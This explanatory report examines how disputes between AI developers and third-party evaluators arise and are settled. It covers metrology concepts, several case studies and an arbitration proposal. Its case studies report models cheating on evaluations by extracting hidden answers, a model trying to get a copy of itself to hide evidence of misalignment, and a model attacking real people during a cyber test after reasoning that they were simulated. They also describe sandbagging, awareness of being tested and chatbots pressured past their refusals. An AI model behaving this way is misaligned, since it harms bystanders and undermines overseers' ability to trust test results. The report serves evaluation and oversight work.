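# Who settles disputed third-party evaluations of frontier AI models

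## What is a third-party evaluation, and what can be disputed about it?

A third-party evaluation is a test of an AI model by an organisation other than the model's developer. Developers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Governments and the public are most concerned with tests of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time. Evaluators include nonprofits, research groups, commercial testers and government institutes. They test, for example, whether a model could break into a company's network without human help, or whether a determined user could get it to answer requests it normally refuses.

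Developers often invite these tests. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the developers' own industry body, gives three reasons: to confirm the developer's tests, to try other methods on the same question, and to bring in expertise the company lacks. Some evaluators also test released models without asking the developer. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 of the nonprofit's model evaluation reports. Twelve involved a partnership with the developer, and the other three covered Chinese models from the DeepSeek and Qwen families. METR takes no payment for this work, though companies give it access and free usage.

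Consistent evaluation practices "are only beginning to emerge", according to *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a 2026 request for comments on a draft guide from NIST, the US standards institute.

### One evaluation, from access to report

In June 2026, METR (2026) published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The evaluation shows how many choices go into a reported number.

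The evaluation began with access to the model. An outside evaluator usually cannot run a closed model on its own machines, so it sends requests to the developer's servers. OpenAI gave this kind of access to the final checkpoint (a fixed, saved version of a model's weights) and to a "railfree" version, which, judging by the name, had safeguards removed. Safeguards are the filters and monitors that developers put around a model. A test without them comes closer to measuring what the model can do, rather than what an ordinary customer can get from it with safeguards on. OpenAI also supplied the model's raw reasoning text, a setup guide and answers to a questionnaire.

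Access is often more limited than this. METR had ten business days to evaluate Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, and used five tasks (METR, 2026). For Claude Mythos 5.2, METR tested a snapshot that it elsewhere labels "Model 3 Early", and its published observations date from almost seven weeks before the summary came out (METR, 2026).

Next, METR gave GPT-5.6 Sol a suite of software tasks designed to estimate its time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. The model worked through a harness, the software around it during a test, which includes its prompts, tools, memory, retries and control loop. The evaluator also sets a budget of attempts, time or tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), which can greatly affect the result. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites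 a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at 100 million.

The GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation was difficult to score because the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested on the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's standard practice is to count cheating as failure, which gives a time horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Discarding the cheating attempts gives an estimate of 71 hours (13 to 11,400 hours). Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours, far outside the range in which the task suite gives reliable results. METR does not regard any of the three estimates as a robust measurement.

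It still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. The inference seems reasonable, but a reader who distrusts developers' numbers has little else to rely on. METR (2026) similarly based its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 primarily on background trends and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. METR (2026) ran 38 of its hardest software tasks on Claude Mythos 5 and could not set an upper limit on what the model could do.

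The last step was the report, which OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve. METR had an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential material, and it changed no conclusions at their request. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the exercise as formal oversight. In a more extensive study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic used a similar right to redact most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it.

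### The words for what can go wrong

Metrology, the science of measurement, has precise terms for the gap between 11 hours and 270. Suppose a buyer and a seller disagree about the length of a one-metre steel rod, which their contract specifies at 20 °C. The seller measures it at 20 °C and the buyer at 23 °C. Both read their instruments correctly, but the buyer's figure is three or four hundredths of a millimetre larger because steel expands as it warms.

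A measurand is the exact quantity that a measurement is meant to determine. JCGM (2012), the international committee that maintains the vocabulary of metrology, gives the example of a rod whose length at 20 °C is the measurand. Anyone who measures the rod at 23 °C must apply a correction.

Error is the measured value minus a reference value. If a rod has a certified length of 1,000.00 mm and a laboratory measures 1,000.02 mm, the error is 0.02 mm. Error can't be computed without a reference value, but a laboratory can estimate uncertainty from what it knows about its own instruments and readings. Uncertainty describes the spread of values that the rod's length could reasonably have, and laboratories often state it as a standard deviation, called the standard uncertainty. Some of it, which JCGM calls definitional uncertainty, comes from how the measured quantity is defined. If the rod's ends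 are slightly rough, "the length" has no single value at a fine enough scale, and a better instrument will not remove that uncertainty.

Repeatability is how closely readings agree when the same people measure the same rod with the same equipment, in the same place, over a short time. Reproducibility is how closely they agree when the place, the people and the equipment change. The committee allows the procedure to change too, but testing laboratories commonly use "reproducibility" to mean agreement between different laboratories that follow one written method.

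These terms apply to AI too, some more easily than others. "GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon" is an incomplete definition of a measurand, like "the rod's length" with no temperature given. A complete one would specify the checkpoint, the safeguards, the harness, the budget and the treatment of cheating. The interval of 5 to 40 hours around METR's lowest estimate is uncertainty in the ordinary sense, and more tasks would probably narrow it. The gap between 11.3 and 270 hours comes from using two definitions of success, so extra runs would not close it.

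Error in a score is hard to establish because no institute certifies a model's true ability, so there is no reference value to compare the score with. If two evaluators report 40% and 55%, they cannot tell from the scores alone which of them is wrong, or whether they measured different things.

Even simple tests do not repeat exactly, because model outputs vary from run to run, including at the setting meant to remove randomness. Epoch AI, a research group that runs many benchmarks, tried several prompts and settings with one model on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, and Epoch saw about as much variation with a single implementation. This is unsurprising, because a score near 77% on 198 independent questions has a standard uncertainty of √(0.77 × 0.23 / 198), or about 3 percentage points. NIST has since applied a more elaborate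 statistical model to results from 22 frontier models on three benchmarks, and reports that this method often estimates uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

Reproducibility is worse, at least for tests in which the model acts over many steps. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of programming problems, Epoch AI reports that changing only the harness shifted results by up to 11% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model. The company hosting the model can also affect results, because some hosts cut answers short or returned errors, which Epoch's experiment counted as failures. Two evaluators can therefore run the same benchmark on the same model and publish quite different numbers without either making a mistake.

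### Valid for which claim?

Close agreement between laboratories does not make a test valid. Validity is the degree to which a test measures what its result is said to show. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says the validity of existing benchmarks and audits is often weak, because they may pick up test-taking quirks, transfer poorly to real use, or miss abstract targets such as deception.

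A valid set-up depends on the claim being tested, and OpenAI's playbook of May 2026 distinguishes three kinds. A capability claim is that a model can do something when a skilled user tries hard. Testing it requires strong elicitation, which means trying hard to get the model's best performance, with a good harness and a generous budget. If scores are still rising when the budget runs out, the result is only a lower bound. A comparison claim is that one model outperforms another. The evaluator should keep tasks, scoring and budget fixed, and choose the harness, or a fixed set of harnesses, in advance. A safeguard claim is that protections withstand attack, so the evaluator has to mount the strongest credible attack within a stated budget. A score that is good evidence for a comparison can therefore be poor evidence of a model's limits.

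OpenAI also lists five hazards that can spoil a result:

- Reward hacking: the model earns credit through a shortcut. An earlier model, GPT-5.4, first appeared to have a time horizon of roughly 13 hours. After human reviewers removed successes that came from reward hacking, the estimate fell to about 6.
- Refusals: the model declines a task that it could have done, which hides its ability.
- Contamination: the model has seen the questions or answers in training, or finds them online during the test. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), a paper on attack testing, makes the point that a benchmark sound for one version of a system can become useless for comparing it with the next.
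- Broken problems: a task has a wrong official answer, a missing file or an unfair scoring rule.
- Sandbagging: the model deliberately underperforms. Apollo Research, an evaluator that looks for deception, told GPT-5.5 in effect that high scores might block its release. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of those samples its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it recognised an alignment test. That complicates the reassuring result.

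OpenAI's playbook is a developer's account of what makes a test valid, and parts of it seem to reflect a developer's interests. It asks evaluators of OpenAI's models' capabilities to run at least a baseline through Codex, OpenAI's own product. There is a fair technical reason for this, since a bare harness can hide real ability. But the playbook also classes avoidable under-elicitation as a measurement failure, which gives a developer a ready objection to any score it finds too low. OpenAI does not say who would decide whether an evaluator's harness was good enough.

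The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, agrees in its *Best Practice* that weak elicitation gives misleading results. It also warns that evaluators can tune prompts until they fit the test itself, a danger not among OpenAI's five. It therefore advises evaluators to tune on one set of questions and report results from another. Epoch AI has a similar worry about harnesses customised for each model.

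### Six kinds of dispute

Nearly every step of an evaluation gives the two sides something to disagree about. The examples below are invented.

| Subject of the dispute | Example |
|---|---|
| Which system the evaluator tested | The evaluator used a March checkpoint; the developer released a later one in April. |
| How strongly the evaluator elicited performance | The evaluator allowed 50 steps per task; the developer says the model needs 500. |
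| How the evaluator scored the answers | The model passed by reading a hidden file; one side counts a success, the other a failure. |
| Whether the answer key is right | The developer says that 11 of 100 chemistry questions have wrong official answers. |
| What the result implies about risk | Both accept that the model completes 30% of hacking exercises; only the evaluator thinks release unsafe. |
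| What the evaluator may publish | The evaluator wants to print a transcript; the developer calls it a trade secret. |

Disputes about scoring are easy to confuse with disputes about the answer key. A dispute about the answer key concerns a fact, such as one in chemistry, that a chemist can look up or work out, whereas the parties to a scoring dispute may agree on everything the model did and disagree about the scoring rule. Whether the developer wants a high score depends on what is being tested, because a high score on programming helps sell the product, while a high score on building weapons can delay its release. A real dispute may involve several of the six kinds.

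### Three things "adjudicate" can mean

Adjudicating a dispute means settling it with some authority, but the word covers three jobs. One is to find the right number, usually by measuring again. Another is to rule on whether the evaluator did the test properly, which may not require a new measurement. The third is to decide what follows from the result, such as whether a developer may release a model or must add safeguards first.

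The Frontier Model Forum describes three kinds of outside check on a developer's own tests that correspond fairly closely to these jobs. In replication testing, an assessor reruns the evaluation, which requires a nearly identical model version and full records of the original procedure. The Forum acknowledges that both are often hard to get. In a methodology review, experts examine whether the test measures what it should, but they cannot catch faults that appear only when someone runs it. In a holistic review, assessors follow the argument from evidence to safety conclusion, working mainly from documents. The Forum presents all three as help for the developer, and none of them is binding.

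The case of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how the jobs differ. A second laboratory could repeat the whole suite and find much the same pattern, with a low figure if cheating counts as failure and a very high one if it counts as success. Somebody would still have to rule on how to count cheating. If that ruling made 11.3 hours the official time horizon, it would not settle whether a model with that time horizon is safe to release. A dispute over publication doesn't fit any of these jobs well, because it depends mostly on the contract the evaluator signed to get access.

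## How have disputes between developers and evaluators ended so far?

Most published scores never lead to a dispute, at least on simple tests. Epoch AI ran GPQA-Diamond on one model from each of eight developers and compared its results with the scores the developers had published.

| Model | Developer's score (%) | Epoch's score (%) | Epoch's standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | 2.2 |
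| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | 2.7 |

Mistral had published no score, so Epoch used an outside evaluator's figure that Mistral endorsed. Epoch then divided the gap between each developer's score and the one Epoch measured by that gap's standard error. The largest gap was one standard error, and about two would have counted as significant. Six of the eight developers reported higher scores than Epoch measured, but this is weak evidence of inflation, since eight coin tosses split at least that unevenly 29% of the time.

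With standard errors of 2 to 3 points, Epoch's comparison could miss a developer overstating its score by up to 4 to 6 points. It also covers only one model per developer, from 2023 to 2025. And GPQA gives developers and evaluators few choices to dispute, because multiple-choice questions need no tools and hardly any harness. The five disputes below concern evaluations that left both sides many more choices, so the GPQA result is probably a poor guide to them.

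### OpenAI's scores on FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems that Epoch AI created and runs. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its unreleased o3 model had solved more than 25% of the problems. Most rival models scored around 2%. On 18 April 2025 Epoch reported that o3 had scored about 10% in its own evaluation.

In *OpenAI's o3*, Crouse (2025) gives two possible reasons for the gap: OpenAI's December figure came from a prerelease version of the model, and the number of problems in the benchmark had changed since then. The amount of computing time probably differed too, judging by a similar disagreement over a smaller model, o3-mini.

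OpenAI reported that o3-mini, using its high reasoning setting and a Python tool, solved over 32% of FrontierMath on the first attempt. Epoch got 11% with the same model and reasoning setting. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* (2025) quotes Epoch as saying that OpenAI might have used a better harness, more computing time or a different selection of problems, but that Epoch lacked "full insight into their methods". Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, later commented under the essay that OpenAI had allowed the model drastically longer reasoning time than users could get. Another commenter, citing Glazer, concluded that OpenAI had probably reported results from its best internal version, while Epoch had tested the public one.

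If that is right, neither OpenAI nor Epoch made a mistake. OpenAI measured what o3-mini could do with resources that only OpenAI had, and Epoch measured what a customer could buy. How much the gap matters depends on what a reader wants to know. Both sets of figures put o3 and o3-mini fairly close together, so either would have supported a similar comparison of the two models. But they differed by a factor of two and a half on how much difficult mathematics o3 could do.

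Computing time doesn't straightforwardly explain how the results varied with difficulty. OpenAI reported nearly the same success rate on the hardest tier of problems (over 28%) as on the whole set. Epoch, testing o3-mini at its medium setting, found a much higher rate on the easiest tier than on the other two. Longer reasoning might help most on hard problems and so flatten the difference between tiers, or the two sets of problems may not have been comparable.

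Nobody outside OpenAI could rerun its test, because OpenAI had not released the December version of o3. A third laboratory would also have needed the benchmark's questions. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owns the 300 questions at the core of the benchmark. Epoch may test any model on them and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the questions.

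OpenAI also had the solutions to most of the questions, which raised the suspicion that its models had an unfair advantage. Epoch was finalising a set of 50 problems for which OpenAI would receive only the questions. A score on that set would help show whether access to the solutions had mattered, but would do much less to explain the gap between 25% and 10%. With 50 problems, a score of 25% has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, and a low score could still result from a weaker harness or a shorter time limit.

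The dispute ended without a ruling or a retraction, and both pairs of figures remain in circulation. The most informative explanation of the o3-mini gap came in the comments under an essay. Even if the two sides had agreed on a percentage, it would still have been unclear what that percentage meant. Glazer had expected a model that scored 25% to easily win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. The essay's author, a former Olympiad medallist, could not get o3-mini to solve a single recent Olympiad problem, though he or she used the ordinary chat interface and made only a few tries per problem. The author attributed the difference mainly to the type of question, since FrontierMath problems require an answer that a computer can check, such as a number, while Olympiad problems require a proof.

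### Chatbots on voting rules

A more recent dispute concerned information that voters could look up themselves. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a study of seven chatbots and AI search products. The contractor, Dewey Digital, took its questions word for word from popular Google autocomplete searches. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that 13.9% of answers about voting logistics in an October sample were outdated or factually wrong. In 5.9% of answers, the error could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline.

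The results varied widely by product. One in three answers from Anthropic's Claude was wrong or outdated, compared with one in four from Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten from OpenAI's ChatGPT. In one case, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan congressional district that were later than the real ones.

Anthropic objected that the nonprofit had tested Claude partly through the API, the interface that software developers use, and not only through the product that voters use. A company spokesperson said that some of Claude's safeguards may therefore not have been active. The nonprofit answered that it had separately compared Claude's answers through the API and on the web and found them comparable. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of reporting by the US broadcaster NPR, includes both statements.

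The dispute is about which system the evaluator tested, and Anthropic's point is reasonable in principle. A voter who opens Claude's website gets default instructions that a bare API request may lack. But the spokesperson said only that safeguards "may" have been inactive and did not offer a competing error rate. The testers addressed the objection with an internal comparison that readers cannot check. On balance, the testers' argument seems stronger, but it would be much more convincing if they published the paired answers.

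Anthropic ran its own test, using over 600 prompts about the midterms. Claude Opus 4.7 triggered a web search on 92% of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 95%, which Anthropic took to show that users consistently reach up-to-date information. But the test measured how often the models searched, which doesn't establish whether their answers were right. A model can search, find last year's deadline and repeat it. Both results can be true, so Anthropic's doesn't rebut the one-in-three figure.

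OpenAI appears to have objected to a different test, a small one that NPR ran itself. Reporters posed as three New York voters and asked five chatbots whom to vote for. All five declined at first, but the reporters got around most of the refusals by saying they were in a hurry. After two or three prompts, every chatbot except Google's Gemini had given at least one of the voters a list of candidates. An OpenAI spokesperson said that "the experiment described" deliberately sought a particular response and did not represent how most voters use ChatGPT. That description fits the reporters' pressing for names, but it hardly fits the study that found the one-in-ten error rate, which copied its questions from common searches. OpenAI therefore does not appear to have disputed that rate.

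OpenAI and NPR were also arguing about different claims. OpenAI is right that a reporter pressing for a list of candidates proves little about how often ordinary voters receive one. Anthropic made a similar point, reporting that requests for advice on how to vote appeared in about 0.01% of a sample of US Claude conversations in late September. But pressing the chatbots is the proper test of whether they hold to a rule against recommending candidates, and a few failures are enough to show that they don't. Abdiaziz Ahmed of the Brennan Center, a policy institute, took this view and told NPR that such a rule "has to work every time."

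Checking would have been far easier here than with FrontierMath, because anyone can type the same questions into the public products and compare the answers with what election offices publish. But the products change quickly. Anthropic had recently updated the default instructions for Claude on its website to improve responses to requests for voting advice, and Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's handling of election questions. A check in late November would have tested different systems, after the deadlines had passed. The dispute ended with NPR publishing the claims and replies side by side the day before the election.

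### The Leaderboard Illusion

The evaluator LMArena runs a public leaderboard on which visitors see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh and colleagues (2025) argued that the leaderboard's rules favoured a few large developers. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, a developer whose models appear on the leaderboard.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" mainly criticized LMArena's private testing. LMArena let developers enter unreleased variants of a model, see how they scored and publish only the one they chose. The researchers counted 27 private variants from Meta before it released Llama 4. They also argued that the largest developers received a disproportionate share of the voting data, which could help them tune their models to the leaderboard.

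Private testing can inflate a score even if nobody cheats. Suppose a developer enters 27 equally good variants, and each rating has a standard error of 10 points. On average, the highest rating will be about 20 points too high by chance alone. If the developer publishes only that rating, readers will see the error as a gain.

LMArena replied that the paper contained factual errors and that its simulations rested on an unrealistic assumption. It argued that variants do differ in quality, so a developer that picks the highest scorer is mostly picking a better model. Both arguments are valid but incomplete. The size of the bias depends on how much the variants differ compared with the noise in their ratings, and on how many new votes the chosen model collects after release, because those votes gradually reduce the effect of luck on its rating.

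Settling the size of the effect would require the ratings of all the private variants and the votes behind them. LMArena held the full records, while the researchers had to work from public data and votes they had collected themselves, which left them open to the charge of miscounting. The exchange ended with each side having published its position. Outside readers could see that the selection problem was real, but could not tell how many points it had added to any particular model's score.

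### The July 2026 cybertesting incident

The next case began with a security failure at an evaluator. On 28 July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data leaving its systems during a cybersecurity test. Its *Incident Report*, published a week later, disclosed that AISI had run one hacking exercise 122 times across several models. In 10 of those runs, nine of them involving Claude Mythos 5, a model had acted without authorisation against real people and organisations on the live internet. In the most serious run, the model attacked a software maintainer who had nothing to do with the exercise. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

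Anthropic had grounds to call the test unrepresentative. Its *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) points out that AISI had deliberately left internet access on, which the institute no longer does as standard, and that the test ran without the safeguards used on Anthropic's general-release models. AISI accepted part of the responsibility, admitting that the evaluation's design had "to some degree" enabled the behaviour, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026).

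But Anthropic did not use these conditions to dismiss the result. In August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed this incident and three others to a failure of operational security and two faults in the company's models. The faults were a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task and "motivated reasoning", in which a model reasons its way to the conclusion that lets it carry on.

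On 23 October, Anthropic and AISI published separate analyses. They agreed on the basic facts, and both found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model tested. AISI also reached a similar conclusion to Anthropic's about motivated reasoning. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) presents AISI's evidence.

The AISI researchers replayed the incident in a simulation. They took the summary the model used to track its work, added evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise, and let the model continue. With enough evidence, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person. It still attacked in every sample, even after 16 additions of evidence. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

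The researchers also listed 15 kinds of bad argument about whether the maintainer was real, and every one they observed supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 produced more of these arguments than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability can't explain them. This is fairly strong evidence of a bias towards finishing the task, although it depends on reading the model's own reasoning and answers, which nobody can fully verify.

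The two organisations differ on why Anthropic's later models behaved better, though this may not amount to a disagreement, because AISI's researchers say they cannot tell. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) gives the two possible explanations as improved training and awareness of being evaluated.

Their uncertainty comes from a second experiment, with 100 simulated scenarios and eight models. Mythos 5 reached the final stage of an unauthorised attack in 60% of samples, compared with 1% for Claude Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5. The newer Anthropic models may have behaved well because they are better aligned, or because they recognised that they were being tested. They raised the possibility of an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of samples.

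More runs of the same simulation would not show which of these explanations is right. A researcher would need either a test that the newer models cannot recognise or detailed information about how Anthropic trained them. Järviniemi and colleagues say they lack the training information, and of the two organisations only Anthropic has it. Anthropic has an obvious interest in the explanation that credits its training. AISI has an interest too, because a fault in the model draws attention away from AISI's own containment failure. Its researchers do, however, stress that containment has to work however a model behaves.

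The incident also weakens the objection, which developers can raise against almost any simulated test, that the model knew it was in a simulation and would have acted differently in real life. In July, Mythos 5 reasoned that its target was simulated, but the target was a real person. The AISI researchers therefore advise evaluators to treat misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model says that nothing is real. This advice seems right for Mythos 5 but is harder to apply to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which correctly stated in 89% of samples from the simulation that its tool results were fabricated. The researchers excluded GPT-6 Astra from their replay of the incident for a similar reason.

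The arrangements for checking were better than in the other cases. A few researchers at each organisation could read the complete transcripts, and a larger group could read redacted ones. AISI was also sharing the transcripts with METR for an independent review. The two October analyses were not fully independent of each other, because the teams discussed their findings as they worked. But by then the teams had narrowed the dispute to one question that a third party with access to Anthropic's training records could make progress on.

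### METR's two reviews of an Anthropic risk report

Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research and development. METR reviewed that part of the report, with access to some non-public material. It agreed with the conclusion but found that the evidence did not adequately support it.

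METR mainly criticized Anthropic's survey of how people used the model. METR thought the sample was too small, the answer options too coarse and the framing unhelpful, and its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", and if a survey has 20 people, a single answer is worth five percentage points. METR also objected that the report considered only full automation of AI research and overlooked the danger from AI that greatly speeds up research before it can fully automate it.

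METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had only the report's evidence. It agreed because of what had emerged since the model's release. Its own evaluations indicated that Opus 4.6 could not do research and development in key domains, and there had been no public reports of the model automating any of them. The evaluations are the stronger reason, because a company that had automated part of its research might well not announce it.

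After the exchange, METR published two versions of its review. The original covers the report as Anthropic first supplied it. The updated version accounts for revisions that METR expected to appear in the public report, though perhaps in different wording. METR recommended that readers use the original, explained the differences in an appendix, and promised a third version if the final changes materially affected its opinion.

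This dispute came closer than the other four to a published correction. METR could not order one, but it could read the draft argument and some of the material behind it, name specific faults, and publish its criticism whether or not Anthropic fixed them. METR also kept the original review as the recommended one, so the revisions did not erase the record of what had been wrong. Outside readers still could not check the non-public material and had to trust METR's account of it.

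### Findings that receive no public response

In each of these cases somebody responded publicly, which is probably unusual. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a November 2026 study from Harvard's Belfer Center, looked for public responses to third-party findings in general.

Researchers collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026, and extracted 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models. They kept 211 that were adverse, rested on empirical results, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and described what might be a credible hazard by the standards of developers' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met the researchers' preset criteria for significant risk.

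They found no specific and proportionate public response from the company for 154 of the 179 (86%). They documented some uptake in government policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action.

The 86% figure depends on a strict definition of a response. The company had to make a specific change, such as altering the model, adding a safeguard or restricting access. It also had to document the change publicly and attribute it explicitly to the finding. A company that fixed a fault without announcing it, or announced the fix without crediting the evaluator, did not count as responding. Microsoft's general statement that it had improved Copilot's election answers would probably not count for the same reason.

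A public rebuttal would not count either. If a developer publicly demonstrated that an evaluator's answer key was wrong, and sensibly changed nothing, the case would still be among the 154. The figure measures how rarely the public can trace a particular repair to an outside finding, and the strict definition is reasonable for that purpose. It does not show how often developers stayed silent, let alone how often they ignored dangers.

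The study covers only what evaluators published, so it would miss any finding that a developer persuaded an evaluator to drop or blocked under an access contract. It therefore can't show how often developers and evaluators disagree in private, or who prevails when they do.

Developers presumably never responded to many of the 154 findings, but silence isn't necessarily a concession. A developer may have no good answer. It may also say nothing because it has fixed the problem and doesn't want to advertise how the attack worked, because it thinks the test was poor and doesn't want to publicize it by replying, because it has already replaced the model, or because its lawyers advised against comment. It may never have read the report. Some of these reasons imply that the finding was correct, others that it was wrong, and several imply neither.

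A finding that the developer never answered has not been rebutted, and it was not necessarily too weak to deserve a reply. A new test of the current model could show whether the hazard is still there. If the hazard is gone, the test would not show whether the developer acted on the finding or removed the hazard by accident while changing something else.

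## Who has the final word today?

Nobody has general authority to settle disputes between a developer and an evaluator. The developer often controls what an evaluator may publish from non-public evidence, and the European Commission can restrict or recall a model in the EU. Neither power includes deciding which of two test results is right, though the Commission comes closer because it can run its own test. In the United States, state laws mostly govern what developers must disclose, and Congress has not passed the federal bills that would go further.

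### What evaluators sign

An evaluator that wants more than public access has to sign a contract, which usually determines who controls the report. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under what it calls a standard non-disclosure agreement. If METR and OpenAI had disagreed about the resulting post, OpenAI's legal right to block some conclusions would presumably have overridden their informal understanding about the purpose of the review.

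Despite that right, METR could freely publish any part of the evaluation that depended only on information that had since become public. Once OpenAI had released the model, anyone could try to reproduce a score, so OpenAI could do little to suppress it. OpenAI had more power over METR's judgement of the risk, which rested partly on benchmark scores from OpenAI. It could have blocked publication of that judgement to the extent that those scores were still private. The developer's veto is therefore strongest over the interpretation of results, where outside readers most need an independent opinion.

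OpenAI does not seem to have abused its position. METR says the review did not soften the post's tone, and the published version includes unflattering material from OpenAI's own incident records, such as the model's attempts to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. But readers see only the evaluations that survive review. If a developer blocked a post, the public might never know the evaluation had taken place. The right to disclose redactions, which METR kept in its later study of Anthropic, partly solves this problem. Including it in every such contract would be useful and would burden developers very little.

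OpenAI has published excerpts from the agreements it uses for testing before release. In its November 2025 account of external testing, the company said it reviews evaluators' publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. A review for factual accuracy could cover a lot, including which checkpoint the evaluator tested, what budget it allowed and whether the answer key was right. If a developer can hold back a report until it considers the facts accurate, it rules first on many of the disputed points and may be the only party to do so.

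The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, recommends a baseline for these contracts called AEF-1. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) says it covers the evaluator's identity, the scope of the work, the limits on access and the constraints on publication. The paper also cites AEF-1 to support letting auditors choose their own metrics and success criteria, though a developer might prefer that they validate the ones it has chosen. If AEF-1 were widely used, readers would know whether a developer could have vetoed a report, but not whether the report was right.

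Evaluators who test only public products, as the election researchers did with the seven chatbots, don't need anyone's approval to publish. But they usually can't test a model without its safeguards or read its raw reasoning, and the developer can close their accounts. Brundage and colleagues recommend safe harbours, meaning legal protection for good-faith testing by auditors who follow established practice.

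If a contract dispute reached court, the judge would mainly interpret the agreement, for example to decide whether the transcript was confidential or whether the evaluator published before the developer approved. The judge could answer both questions without considering whether GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon is closer to 11 hours or 270 hours.

### A proposal for arbitration

Brundage and colleagues also propose a procedure for disagreements, as part of a plan in which private auditors with access to confidential material would check frontier developers' safety and security claims. The contributors come from METR, Apollo Research, Epoch AI and more than 20 other organisations. No contributor is listed as working for a frontier developer, so the plan does not show what developers would accept.

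The procedure starts before any testing, with a contract that defines the audit's scope and each side's responsibilities. The auditor can also register its questions, metrics and success criteria before it knows the results. Registration would prevent some scoring disputes. If the auditor has registered that cheating counts as failure, the parties can later argue only about whether the auditor applied that rule, or whether the rule was a bad one that the developer should have challenged earlier.

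After the auditor drafts its findings, the company gets defined opportunities to correct factual errors, supply evidence that the auditor missed and respond to preliminary conclusions. The auditor documents the company's responses and, "where appropriate", includes them in the final record, so that readers can see each objection and how the auditor dealt with it. This would improve on the disputes over FrontierMath and the election chatbots, where readers had to piece together each side's position from press statements and comments. But someone could still use the words "where appropriate" to keep an awkward exchange out, and it is not clear who would decide.

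Disagreements that this process does not resolve go to what Brundage and colleagues call structured escalation, such as arbitration. They say escalation should not significantly delay the audit. They also suggest arbitration for disputes about redactions, at least until a standard-setting body exists to handle them.

An arbitrator is a private judge whose decision both sides agree in advance to accept. Courts in most countries enforce such decisions and rarely reconsider the merits, so the arbitrator would have the final word. But the proposal leaves open who would arbitrate, what standard of proof would apply and what access the arbitrator would have.

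Finding arbitrators would be hard. In commercial arbitration, each side often appoints one member of a panel, and those two choose a chair. Few people understand both arbitration and test harnesses, and many of those who understand harnesses work for developers or evaluators. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial relationships and observe cooling-off periods when they move to or from industry. Arbitrators would presumably need similar rules, which would shrink the pool further.

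The standard of proof could decide a case by itself. Suppose an auditor reports that a model can guide a novice through a dangerous procedure, the company replies that the test leaked hints, and the arbitrator thinks the finding is 60% likely to be sound. The arbitrator would uphold the finding if the auditor only had to show that it is more likely right than wrong, or if the company had to disprove it. If the auditor had to provide clear and convincing evidence, the arbitrator would probably reject it.

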